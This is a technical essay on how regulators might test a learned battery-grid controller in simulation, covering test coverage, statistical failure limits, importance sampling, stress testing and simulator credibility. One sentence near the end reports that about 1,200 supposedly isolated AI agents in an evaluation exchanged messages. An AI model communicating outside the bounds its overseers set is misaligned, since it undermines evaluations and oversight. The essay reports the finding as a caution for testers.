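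Each sum stands for its remainder after division by 5. Since 5 is prime, the levels of any two factors determine $a$ and $b$, so every pair of levels occurs in exactly one test.

Suppose the controller has a flaw that appears only when demand is at 120 percent, there is no wind and the battery is down to 10 percent. The controller starts recharging the battery at the peak, when power from elsewhere already fills the line, and overloads the line. The 25 tests include each pair of these conditions, but in three different tests, so no test combines all three and the flaw goes undetected.

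| Demand (%) | Wind (%) | Lines out | Volatility (dollars per megawatt-hour) | Delay (seconds) | Charge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 | 4 | 80 | 300 | 90 |
| 120 | 90 | 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

None of the 25 tests combines all three conditions, so the controller can pass them all and still have the flaw. The share of combinations that the tests miss grows quickly as failures require more conditions.

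| Conditions needed together | Possible combinations | Included in the 25 tests | Fewest tests that include all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 375 | 375 (100%) | 25 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 500 (20%) | 125 |
| 4 | 9,375 | 375 (4%) | 625 |
| 5 | 18,750 | 150 (0.8%) | 3,125 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 25 (0.16%) | 15,625 |

The case for pairwise testing is that many ordinary software faults need only one or two conditions to appear. This is less clearly true of a learned policy, which may combine all its inputs in every decision. Covering every combination of three conditions would take 125 environments, fewer than half of the 300 the applicant has already held back. Three-way coverage seems a reasonable minimum for a grid controller, since the South Australian blackout involved several conditions at once.

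If demand above 100 percent can't coincide with four outages, two of the 25 tests simulate days that can't happen. Those two are also the only tests of 28 other pairs, such as no wind with a 300-second delay, so the applicant has to build replacement tests for those pairs.

### Factors nobody listed

Every measure described so far calculates coverage as a share of a list that somebody wrote. A factor missing from the list can't lower the score, so even full coverage would have missed the diesel problem in the Caltrans example.

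The list also depends on who writes it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies a structured process to airborne collision avoidance and defines a more detailed domain than others had for the same use. A system could therefore have full coverage under one team's list but gaps under another's.

The battery table's six factors, for example, do not include air temperature, although power lines can safely carry less current in hot weather. Suppose the applicant had tested all 15,625 combinations at one temperature. Adding temperature as a seventh factor with five levels would raise the total to 78,125, and coverage would fall from 100 percent to 20 percent without any change to the controller or the tests.

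Hazard analysis can find some missing factors because it starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. A line overloads either because too much power flows through it or because its limit has dropped. Excess flow can be traced to demand, wind, outages and the batteries, and a lower limit can be traced to temperature, which a team that began with the controller's inputs might never consider. In its discussion paper, EASA encourages this kind of check by suggesting that authorities ask how the test evidence connects to the safety assessment.

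Operating data offer another check. Christensen and colleagues build the domain from recorded conditions instead of an expert's list of limits. Each recorded condition $i$ gives any new condition $x$ a score $\alpha_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer the two are. The scores combine as

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big),$$

and $x$ belongs to the domain if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a set threshold. Two recorded evenings that each score 0.5 give a combined score of 0.75. The method can pick up relations that experts find hard to write down, such as how demand and wind vary together with the weather.

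However, the method can only use variables that somebody recorded. It also tends to leave out conditions that have not happened yet. If ten years of grid records contain no day with four outages, a domain built from them may exclude such days. A storm could still cause four in a day next winter, so hazard analysis would include them.

Operating data can still provide some evidence of an unrecorded factor. If two evenings match on all six factors but a line overloads on only one evening, the cause may be chance, a difference within a bin or an unrecorded factor. The applicant could search the grid's past records for such pairs before it seeks approval, and the regulator could require it to investigate every new pair that appears after approval.

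## How many simulated environments are enough?

The applicant's pass criterion allows added overloads in at most 0.1 percent of runs for one held-back set and at most 1 percent for the other. Even if the applicant simulated all 15,000 test days and found no added overload, the result couldn't support either percentage, because the days come from only 300 environments.

### What a clean record can prove

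Let $p$ be the probability that the controller fails in any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The tester can reject every value of $p$ that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value that survives is the 95 percent upper limit:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

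To show that fewer than one run in 100,000 fails, the company needs about 300,000 runs without a failure. If each run lasts a day, that is about 820 years of operation, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a live grid. Any failure increases the number of runs needed.

| Failures observed | 95% upper limit | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
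| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775,000 |

An applicant can easily abuse this limit. Patterson and colleagues advise caution about dropping outliers from reinforcement-learning experiments. If the applicant dismisses a single overload as a software glitch, it claims a limit of 3/n when the data support only 4.7/n, as the table shows. It could also train 20 controllers and submit whichever one passes. If all 20 have true failure rates exactly at the limit, each has a 5 percent chance of a clean record, and the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. The applicant should therefore choose its controller before the final tests begin. A controller repaired after a failure is a new policy, so the count starts again from zero, preferably in environments that the engineers did not use for the repair.

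By the same arithmetic, a safer system needs more testing because it crashes less often. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulation of city traffic in which the planning module of Autoware Universe, a driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles. About 6,000 test episodes were enough to estimate that rate. The paper gives the average human crash rate as 1.86 per million miles, so showing that a system is no worse would take about 1.6 million miles without a crash. Comparing death rates takes even more driving, because deaths are rarer than crashes. A Bloomberg article quoted in Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) estimated that Waymo, which had driven 20 million miles in a decade, would need to drive another 25 times that distance to show with even vague certainty that its cars cause fewer deaths than bus drivers.

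### Why runs are not environments

The 3/n limit assumes that runs are independent, but the applicant's 50 runs in one environment all share the same demand, wind and line outages. Suppose the controller overloads a line every time in 3 percent of environments and never in the others. If the tester draws 100 environments at random, the chance that none of them is bad is $0.97^{100}$, or about 4.8 percent. Rerunning the same environments, however many times, does not change that chance. So when 100 randomly drawn environments include no bad one, about 3 percent of all environments may still be bad. A tester who ran each environment 50 times and treated the 5,000 runs as independent would report a limit of 0.06 percent, fifty times too low.

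For the applicant's 200 ordinary environments, the same reasoning gives a limit of 1.5 percent. Passing all 200 wouldn't establish the promised 0.1 percent, which would take about 3,000 environments. The 1 percent criterion for the extreme set would take about 300, but the applicant has only 100, drawn from the 11,529 combinations that contain at least one held-back level. If the applicant chose those 100 at random and the system passed them all, roughly 340 of the 11,529 could still be bad.

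The company can improve on this without buying more computing time. With $m$ environments and $k$ runs in each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{mk},$$

where the first term comes from differences between environments and the second from chance within them. If the total number of runs $mk$ is fixed, the variance is lowest when $k = 1$. The applicant's 15,000 runs would be enough to try each of the 14,625 combinations outside the training set once, although values between the listed levels would remain untested.

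Reruns are more useful when an environment looks suspicious. If a controller overloads a line in 2 percent of runs in some environment, 50 runs have a 64 percent chance of revealing the problem, compared with 2 percent for a single run. A sensible plan would be to run many environments once, then rerun those in which a line came close to its limit.

These limits apply only to the distribution of environments the tester sampled. If certain combinations are ten times as common in real operation as in the test, a limit of 3 percent becomes 30 percent. The real distribution can also differ from the tested one because a factor is missing from the list, the simulator has an error or a rival changes its policy, and extra runs do not correct for any of these.

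### How many environments does training need?

The upper limit is valid no matter how many environments the company trained on. The company still has to choose how many to use, because a controller that has memorised a few environments will fail the held-back tests. The best-known evidence comes from video games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates new levels with different layouts, objects and starting positions. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on unseen levels.

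In almost all games, agents trained on few levels scored much higher on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised the score on the training levels, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set commonly lowers the training score. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the improvement to the mix of easy and hard levels, which works as an unplanned curriculum.

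In a second experiment, every training episode began on the same first level, and the agent advanced through the levels in a fixed order, moving on only when it succeeded. Agents became competent at the early levels, which looked like progress, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. A battery company would risk the same result if it trained a controller on ten years of grid records, always started from the first day, and restarted after every overload. The controller might learn the opening weeks in detail and seldom reach the second year.

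These results are from 2019, and the figure of 10,000 shouldn't be treated as a constant, since larger neural networks generalised better in the same study. However, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that PPO, the training method behind the original results, and similar algorithms still leave significant gaps between training and test scores in every Procgen game. It uses a standard protocol of 200 training levels in easy mode and 500 in hard mode.

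The applicant trains on 1,000 combinations, and Procgen's results can't establish whether that is enough. The battery controller may need fewer combinations than a game-playing agent needs levels, because two battery environments may differ only in wind output, while two game levels can have entirely different maps. To find out, the applicant could train on 250, 500 and 1,000 combinations and compare results on the held-back ones. If the results are still improving at 1,000, it should train on more.

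### Importance sampling

With plain sampling, most runs simulate uneventful days. A tester could instead use importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous conditions far more often than they occur, then weighting the results to restore the real frequencies. This eases the conflict between representative tests and complete ones. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to satisfy both aims in another way in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*. They select cases from a very large record of everyday driving so that the selection matches real conditions and also includes high-risk corner cases.

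Write $p(x)$ for the probability of a run $x$ under the specification and $q(x)$ for its probability in the altered test. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the controller fails and 0 otherwise. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give the reweighted estimate of the failure rate as

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

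The earlier controller fails only with four lines out, and then in half of all runs. If four outages have a probability of one in a thousand, its failure rate is 0.05 percent. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the tester expects one day with four outages and will probably see no overload. If the tester instead simulates four outages in half of the 1,000 runs, about 250 runs fail, and each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimate is 250 × 0.002/1,000, which is again 0.05 percent, with a standard error of about 5 percent of that value. Plain sampling would need about 670,000 runs to be as precise.

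The gain depends on knowing which conditions cause failures. Suppose the controller has a second flaw, unknown to the tester, that causes an overload on one in 2,000 of the days with fewer than four outages. The true failure rate is then about 0.1 percent. The altered test includes only 500 such days, so it has a 78 percent chance of missing the flaw, in which case the tester reports about half the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, because each failure of this kind has a weight of about 2 when the test does catch one, but a regulator usually sees only one test.

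If the altered test finds no failures, the limit is 3/n multiplied by the largest weight. Here that gives 0.6 percent after 1,000 runs, twice the limit from 1,000 ordinary runs. Importance sampling is therefore a good way to measure a danger the tester already suspects, but a clean result can prove less than one from ordinary sampling.

Automated vehicles can fail in ordinary conditions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes involved neither unusual road conditions nor dangerous behaviour beforehand.

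### Dense learning for driving tests

Importance sampling becomes harder when a run consists of many decisions. Let $s_t$ be the state of the traffic at step $t$ and $u_t$ what the surrounding vehicles do. The weight of a whole run is then a product:

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_t \frac{p(u_t \mid s_t)}{q(u_t \mid s_t)}.$$

In importance sampling, a likelihood ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a run a weight of almost 14,000, so a few runs can dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng (2024) note in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the resulting variance can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenarios.

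One remedy is to change only a few manoeuvres and leave the rest of the traffic normal. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that adding a few hostile manoeuvres this way could greatly reduce the required test miles without biasing the result. The test framework of Liu and colleagues follows this approach. At each step, the software multiplies a manoeuvre's probability in ordinary traffic by its probability of causing a crash. It picks the surrounding vehicle with the highest total and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. All other vehicles behave as usual, so their ratios are 1 and do not affect the product.

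The surrounding vehicles still have to learn when to be hostile, and most of the training data can't teach them this. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that addresses the problem, called dense reinforcement learning. It removes moments irrelevant to safety from the training data, joins the remaining moments, and passes the reward back along the shortened sequence. If a car follows another safely for ten minutes and then brakes for a sudden cut-in, training uses little besides the cut-in.

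Liu and Feng explain the benefit in terms of the estimated gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the neural network. If critical moments make up a share $10^{-r}$ of the data, discarding the rest reduces the variance of this estimate by a factor of at least $10^r$. With one critical moment in 10,000, the factor is at least 10,000. Their theorem assumes that ordinary moments contribute nothing to the gradient on average and that the size of a contribution does not depend on whether the moment is critical. They say that practical use does not strictly require either condition.

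In the field tests, a real automated car drove on two test tracks in Michigan, one urban and one highway, among virtual vehicles trained by the method. According to Michigan Engineering, the method can reduce the required test miles by 99.99 percent and make testing thousands of times faster, although the headline gives a factor of only one thousand for time and cost. A 99.99 percent reduction would cut 500 million miles to 50,000.

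These figures depend on how closely the car under test resembles the surrogate, the stand-in driver model the software uses to predict crashes. Yang and colleagues warn that if the real car is unsafe in states where the surrogate is safe, the test will rarely visit those states and may underestimate the crash rate. They therefore use several surrogates and adjust the mixture as results come in. In simulated overtaking, this method was more efficient than testing in ordinary traffic or in the earlier hostile traffic.

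Applying the method to the battery grid would require a probability model of how rival controllers normally behave, because every weight depends on that model. Driving researchers can fit such a model to extensive records of human drivers. The five rival companies may have produced little comparable data, and any they have produced is no longer useful once they retrain their controllers.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

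Importance sampling estimates how often failures happen. Sometimes a tester first wants to know whether a plausible failure exists at all. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, present in detail, searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E.$$

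Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, such as a line fault or a gust of wind, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $E$ is the set of failures. Probability matters because a search that ignores it usually finds an absurd failure. In a driving simulation, an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment and cause a crash that no controller could avoid.

A second learning agent chooses the disturbances. At each step, its reward is the natural logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so a less likely disturbance lowers its score more. On the battery grid, a windless hour with probability 0.1 would subtract 2.3 points, and a line fault with probability 0.01 would subtract 4.6. If the run ends in failure, the agent receives a bonus. Otherwise, it receives a penalty that grows with the distance from failure, such as the number of megawatts by which a line stayed below its limit.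 This penalty guides the search by helping the agent distinguish a near miss from an uneventful day.

The search does not need access to the controller's internals. The simulator has to accept a random seed at each step and return the step's probability, whether a failure occurred and how close the system came to one. Anyone can reproduce a failure by replaying its list of seeds, which makes it unusually easy for a regulator to check.

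Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to look for likely near-collisions. They also describe a version that runs two simulators in parallel and searches for events in which the new system fails but an older one does not. This closely matches the applicant's definition of an added overload. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more probable failures than the earlier tree search, and did so more efficiently.

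The controller's failure rate is the combined probability of all the disturbance sequences that cause a failure, not just the one the search finds. One exact sequence might have a probability of one in a billion, but if a million similarly likely sequences also cause an overload, the failure rate is about one in a thousand. Lee and colleagues point out that methods of this kind generally cannot prove that failures are absent, so a search that finds none does not show that the controller is safe. The search may have been poor. A regulator could check the search by planting a known flaw in a copy of the controller and seeing whether the search finds it.

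### Sampling near the boundary

The 3/n limit holds regardless of how results in similar environments are related. A controller that copes with 30 percent wind output will probably cope with 31 percent, and a tester willing to rely on such regularity can use fewer runs. In their test of basic driving skills, Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will very probably pass all cases within a certain distance of it, and they use a smaller distance for harder cases. They then compute a confidence level from the passed cases, but in their example of a car cutting in, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. A regulator who accepted the certificate would also have to accept that assumption.

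*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of regularity to choose test conditions, then calibrates the final decision against other policies. The method starts with a contract that states the distribution of operating conditions and the highest acceptable failure probability, which is 5 percent in the paper's experiments. In each simulated condition, the policy gets a score based on its safety violations, worst outcomes and recovery time. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure.

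Runs near the boundary between safe and failing conditions are the most informative, since a run far inside either region mostly confirms what the tester already expects. A statistical model predicts the score across all conditions, and the software chooses the next run by adding three quantities: how close the predicted score is to 0.8, how uncertain the prediction is, and how common the condition is under the contract. The search took an average of 152 runs per policy, compared with 185 for a similar search that ignored the contract and 280 and 320 for two other testing methods.

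A neural network turns the results into a predicted risk $r$. To correct for overconfidence, the researchers compare its predictions with the outcomes for 500 other policies and derive a safety margin $c$. The decision rule is:

- deploy if $r + c \le 0.05$
- refuse if $r > 0.05$
- abstain in all other cases, and leave a conventional controller in charge

In two simulated factories, a paper mill and a standard chemical plant, 4.4 percent of the policies the method approved were unsafe. The method gave a definite answer in 88.6 percent of cases, a share the paper calls "coverage". The best competing method had a false-approval rate of 8.6 percent and decided 79.8 percent of cases. The option to abstain contributed most, since removing it raised false approvals to 16.4 percent.

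The mathematical guarantee is weaker than one might infer from the 4.4 percent. It ensures only that the probability of a policy being both approved and unsafe is at most 10 percent, so it would still hold if the method approved 10 policies out of 100 and all 10 were unsafe. As a side effect, the rule for the margin prevents any approval unless at least 451 of the 500 calibration policies are either safe or have a predicted risk of 0.95 or more, so the pool must consist mostly of good controllers or obvious failures.

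The guarantee also assumes that the policy under test comes from the same source as the calibration policies and is interchangeable with them. Jang and colleagues list selection bias as a violation, and a company introduces this bias if it submits the best of many training runs. Finding the boundary, training the risk predictor and calibrating it each require separate data, and the predictor must stay fixed. The contract must also match actual conditions. When conditions differed from it by 10 percent, false approvals rose to 7.2 percent. At 30 percent, they reached 19.4 percent, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2 percent.

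The battery table has six factors, and the boundary model can handle five to ten. But the 5 percent threshold would be far too lax for a power grid. At the applicant's threshold of 0.1 percent, the company would need about 3,000 clean scenarios to show that a single calibration policy is safe, or 1.5 million for a pool of 500. Each factory also had only one controller. On the grid, the pool would have to consist of comparable battery controllers, each tested against the same five rivals.

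## When can a simulator be believed?

If the applicant's controller passes 3,000 randomly drawn environments, the regulator learns that it rarely fails in the simulator. Whether the regulator can expect the same on the grid depends on the simulator's credibility. Credibility is the degree to which people can trust a simulator's results for a stated decision, so it can vary from one decision to another.

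In robotics, *DREAM* (2026) reconstructs two real tasks in simulation, putting a block into a bowl and packing fruit, and compares three types of policy on each. The simulated ranking matched the real one in both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but the simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case. A company could therefore rely on this simulator to choose among the three policies, but a regulator could not rely on it to estimate how often one of them fails. The errors are larger in *SimFoundry* (2026), where two policies for stacking dishes succeeded in every real trial but in only 34 and 64 percent of simulated ones.

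Pessimistic errors like these can hide harm from a regulator. The applicant counts only the overloads that don't also occur with the ordinary scheduling program. If the simulator sets the line's limit too low, the line may overload in both runs, and the harm that the learned controller adds won't be counted.

### The FDA's procedure

In November 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a general procedure for judging simulators, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. It covers uses such as simulating the stress in a metal implant instead of breaking hundreds of implants. The procedure builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, and manufacturers are not legally required to follow it. The battery company could adapt the procedure's nine steps as follows.

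| Step | Battery example |
|---|---|
| 1. State the question of interest | Will the controller add overloads on more than 0.1% of days? |
| 2. State the context of use | Simulated days supply the count; a small trial on the grid supplies a check |
| 3. Assess the model risk | High, because a wrong answer could cause an outage |
| 4. Choose the credibility evidence | Code tests, recorded line flows, trial results |
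| 5. Set a target for each kind of evidence | Enough recorded evenings for a statistical comparison |
| 6. Justify the plan | Explain why this evidence would be sufficient |
| 7. Carry out the plan | Run the tests and comparisons |
| 8. Judge the results | Explain whether the evidence supports the intended use |
| 9. Report | Write up credibility separately from the controller's own results |

The question of interest has to concern the real world and be narrower than "is the device safe?" Model risk combines how much the decision relies on the simulation with how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be. For the battery company, a trial on the grid would reduce the reliance on simulation but not the consequences of a wrong decision. At an FDA webinar on the guidance (2024), an FDA reviewer said that winning approval for a device in the highest risk class with simulations alone was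 possible in theory but would be quite challenging in practice.

The sixth step is useful because it comes before the results, when manufacturers can't yet adjust the standard to fit them. The FDA recommends that they submit the plan for comment at that point. No formula converts the evidence into a credibility score. Brent Craven, an FDA adviser, said in the webinar that "it's often a justification". Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same simulator.

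The guidance also excludes statistical and machine-learning models. It would cover the power-flow equations, but not the applicant's three learned models of its rivals. For a model that mixes the two kinds, the FDA's Pras Pathmanathan advised separating them as far as possible. That is difficult on the battery grid, because the learned models respond to prices and change the power flows. The FDA has drafted separate guidance on AI models for drugs. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, lists almost the same steps from that draft: question, context, risk, plan, results and adequacy.

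### From the code to the range of validity

*In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains the technical work behind these steps. The work starts with checking the code. Engineers run the program on a problem whose exact answer they know and compare the results. For example, if two parallel power lines are identical except that one has twice the reactance (opposition to alternating current) of the other, 120 megawatts should split into about 80 and 40. A stricter test checks how fast the error shrinks as the time step gets smaller. If theory predicts that halving the time step should cut the error to a quarter, but the error only halves, the code probably contains a mistake.

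Correct code can still give inaccurate answers if the time steps are too long. The applicant could rerun a sample of days with five-second steps instead of ten. If the number of overloads changes noticeably, ten seconds is too coarse. Simulator users also make mistakes, and the V&V 40 standard lists "use error" as a separate factor, as *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* shows. The wrong step count in the Caltrans example would count as a use error.

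Unlike the work described so far, validation in the FDA's narrower sense requires data from the real grid, because it means comparing a simulator's output with measurements. The applicant could enter last winter's demand, wind, outages and battery output into the simulator and compare the simulated flow on each line with the meter readings. These records must be different from the ones the applicant used to tune the simulator, or the comparison will mostly test how well the tuning worked.

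The comparison also needs an estimate of uncertainty. Suppose the flow peaks at 94 megawatts on every simulated day and the line's limit is 100, so the simulator shows no overloads. If the simulator's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4 megawatts, the real line would overload on about 7 percent of days. Even with a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, it would overload on 0.13 percent of days, still above the applicant's limit for ordinary conditions. A simulator that matches the records well on average may still have a wide margin of error. Errors can come from the model's assumptions, the numerical method, the inputs or the meters.

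Adding detail doesn't necessarily narrow that margin. Viceconti and colleagues point out that complex models usually need more parameters, some of them uncertain, and can hide basic errors. A model of every household's heating, for instance, would need thousands of values that nobody has measured. A simpler demand curve based on meter readings might predict the line's flow better.

The last question is applicability, or how close the conditions in which the engineers validated the simulator are to those in which the regulator wants to use it. If the grid's records include no day with more than two lines out, the engineers can't use them to validate simulated days with four. The applicant's extreme environments would then have the least support from measurements, even though they matter most for safety. The measurements also have to correspond to what the regulator wants to know. If the meters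 record five-minute averages, a good match with them is weak evidence that the simulator correctly reproduces an overload that lasts 30 seconds.

### Why more runs can't repair a wrong simulator

Suppose the simulator leaves out situations that make up a share $q$ of real operation. Write $p_{\text{sim}}$ for the failure rate in the situations it includes and $f$ for the rate in those it omits. Even if the simulator is perfect everywhere else, the real failure rate is

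$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{sim}} + q f.$$

Let $q$ be 0.1 percent, or about one day in three years, and let the simulated failure rate be 1 in 100,000. If the controller always fails in the omitted situations, the real failure rate is about 0.00101, or roughly 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the simulated rate. Adding more simulated runs without failures barely lowers this worst-case rate, because almost all of it comes from the omitted situations.

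| Clean simulated runs | 95% upper limit in the simulator | Highest real rate consistent with that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The worst case may be far too pessimistic. If the controller fails on only 1 percent of the omitted days, those days add just 1 in 100,000 to the real failure rate. But the applicant has to show this, which takes about 300 runs without a failure in a credible simulation of those days. These runs would lower the worst case more than the 30 million in the table, but the applicant can't do them until somebody notices which days are missing.

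Variations that a simulator omits can look trivial but still affect an agent's success. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents that operate apps such as calendars and messengers through the screen. They changed only the apps' appearance and content, such as the font, colours or language. Success was fairly stable within one version, but one agent, Kimi-VL-3B, had an average success rate that ranged from 4 to 63 percent across versions.

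### Physics and behaviour

A simulator has physical fidelity if it reproduces the physical system accurately, and behavioural fidelity if its co-players act as the real ones would. The battery simulator could predict every line flow to within a megawatt and still be wrong about when the rivals sell. Physical fidelity is easier to check, because a line responds to 80 megawatts the same way whoever sends them. How the rivals respond depends on the applicant, and the existing records come from a grid where its controller was not yet operating.

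Replaying the records can't solve this because, as Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains for automated driving, recorded cars follow their old paths whatever the car under test does. Developers need simulated road users that react, and they need to know how realistic those reactions are. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) created *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, the first public competition in simulating realistic road users.

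Each entrant receives one second of recorded traffic and a map, and simulates 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. Waymo compares these with what happened, using measures of motion (such as speed and acceleration), interaction (such as collisions and distance to the nearest object) and position on the road. For each measure, it estimates how probable the recorded value was under the simulation. If three-quarters of the simulated speeds fall in the same narrow band as the recorded speed, the recorded speed gets a likelihood of about 0.75. The realism score is a weighted average of these likelihoods.

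Waymo is not running a formal competition in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 14 entries under the 2025 rules, with scores ranging from 76.98 to 78.58 out of a nominal 100. SMART-R1 has the highest. The top score in Wizwand's separate listing for the latest leaderboard is 78.65. These figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the leading methods have become hard to tell apart by this measure.

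A score of 78.58 doesn't mean that 78.58 percent of the behaviour is realistic. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse calculated the extremes on a set of recordings without collisions or off-road driving. The recorded human driving, submitted as all 32 simulated versions, scored 0.820, and a random policy scored 0.454. Collisions and leaving the road make up half of the score, but how often they happen within one version doesn't affect it. Adding a single collision to each of the 32 versions reduced the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding a collision at every moment of one version barely changed it.

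Cornelisse also tested a copy of human driving with every recorded collision and off-road event removed. It scored only 0.72 because simulated drivers lose points for not reproducing these events, most of which are probably labelling errors. About 4 percent of the recorded paths contain a collision and 16 percent an off-road event. These experiments used training recordings, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those on the leaderboard, but they show that a higher score can mean a closer copy of flawed data.

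For a regulator, the bigger limitation is that the score measures how closely the simulation imitates recorded traffic. Even the simulated automated car is scored on how closely it resembles the recorded one. Waymo requires entrants to model that car separately from the other road users, so that developers could "in principle" replace it with a new release, but the challenge doesn't test what happens when they do. If a new car left longer gaps than any car in the recordings, human drivers might start cutting in front of it, and a simulation with an excellent score might not include drivers who do this.

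The same thing could happen with the batteries. Suppose that three rivals have always sold at six o'clock and two at nine, and that each battery discharges 20 megawatts. The earlier price formula gives a price of 140 dollars at six. In one model, the three rivals always sell at six. In another, they move to nine the day after the price at six falls below 130. Both models reproduce the records perfectly and would get identical realism scores. When the applicant starts selling at six, the price there drops to 120. The next day, 40 megawatts still arrive at nine under the first model, but 100 arrive under the second, which is the most the line could carry in the earlier example.

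Only a large enough experiment on the grid could tell the two models apart. If the regulator capped the applicant at five megawatts, the price would fall only to 135, the rivals would not respond, and the trial would seem to confirm the first model. Neither model includes rivals that learn, and such rivals would make the records out of date even sooner.

Both models also assume that the controllers influence one another only through the market and the grid. Assumptions about the boundary of a test environment can be wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an evaluation had exchanged messages, as described in their report for the evaluation group METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

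### The same policy in simulation and in reality

The most direct check is to run the same policy in the simulator and in the real setting and measure its performance the same way in both. The difference in performance is the sim-to-real gap. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), a study of a robot boat that collects floating waste, includes identical measurement in its definition of the gap. Researchers don't always have a real setting to compare with. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2022) showed a drop in performance for a mobile-phone network controller in *Sim2real for Reinforcement Learning Driven Next Generation Networks*, but their "real" environment was the simulator with random noise added to the traffic.

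*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) distinguishes sim-to-real gaps from differences between policies. A specialised policy averaged 9.8 metres per second in simulation, while the robot rode outdoors at 3.0 to 3.8, but those speeds came from different policies and so don't measure a sim-to-real gap. When one policy faced the same obstacle course in both settings, it succeeded in 99 percent of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones. If its true real-world success rate were 99 percent, the chance of 8 or fewer successes in 10 runs would be about 0.4 percent, so the gap is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because 8 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

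Those studies each involve one learning agent. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two simulated drones to race each other, with rewards for passing gates and finishing laps ahead of the opponent. They then transferred the policies, without further training, to real 32-gram drones in an indoor arena 22 metres long. For comparison, they trained other policies without an opponent, with a reward for progress towards the next gate.

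The speeds of the policy trained by racing differed by 0.43 metres per second between simulation and real flight, compared with 0.76 for the policy trained alone. No failures or collisions occurred in simulation, but some occurred in real flight. The racing policies coped to some extent with opponents they had not met in training, though the results were hard to predict. The indoor arena was also easier than field conditions, since cameras on the walls gave each drone its own exact position and its opponent's.

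Pasumarti and colleagues used the same simulator, random variations in training and hardware for both kinds of policy, and the gaps still differed. The size of the gap therefore depends on the policy as well as the simulator. A battery company can't establish a simulator's credibility for its own controller by showing that the simulator worked well for somebody else's, and it should repeat the comparison after retraining its controller.

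The drone researchers could also put their opponents' actual policies into the simulator. The battery company has only stand-ins for its rivals, so any gap it measures between the simulation and the grid will mix physical errors with behavioural ones. It can separate them afterwards by replaying the recorded output of all six batteries in the simulator. If the meters showed a peak of 97 megawatts, the replay gives 95, and the original simulation gave 80, then the physics accounts for 2 megawatts of the error and the stand-ins for the other 15.

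## Where do regulators already rely on simulation?

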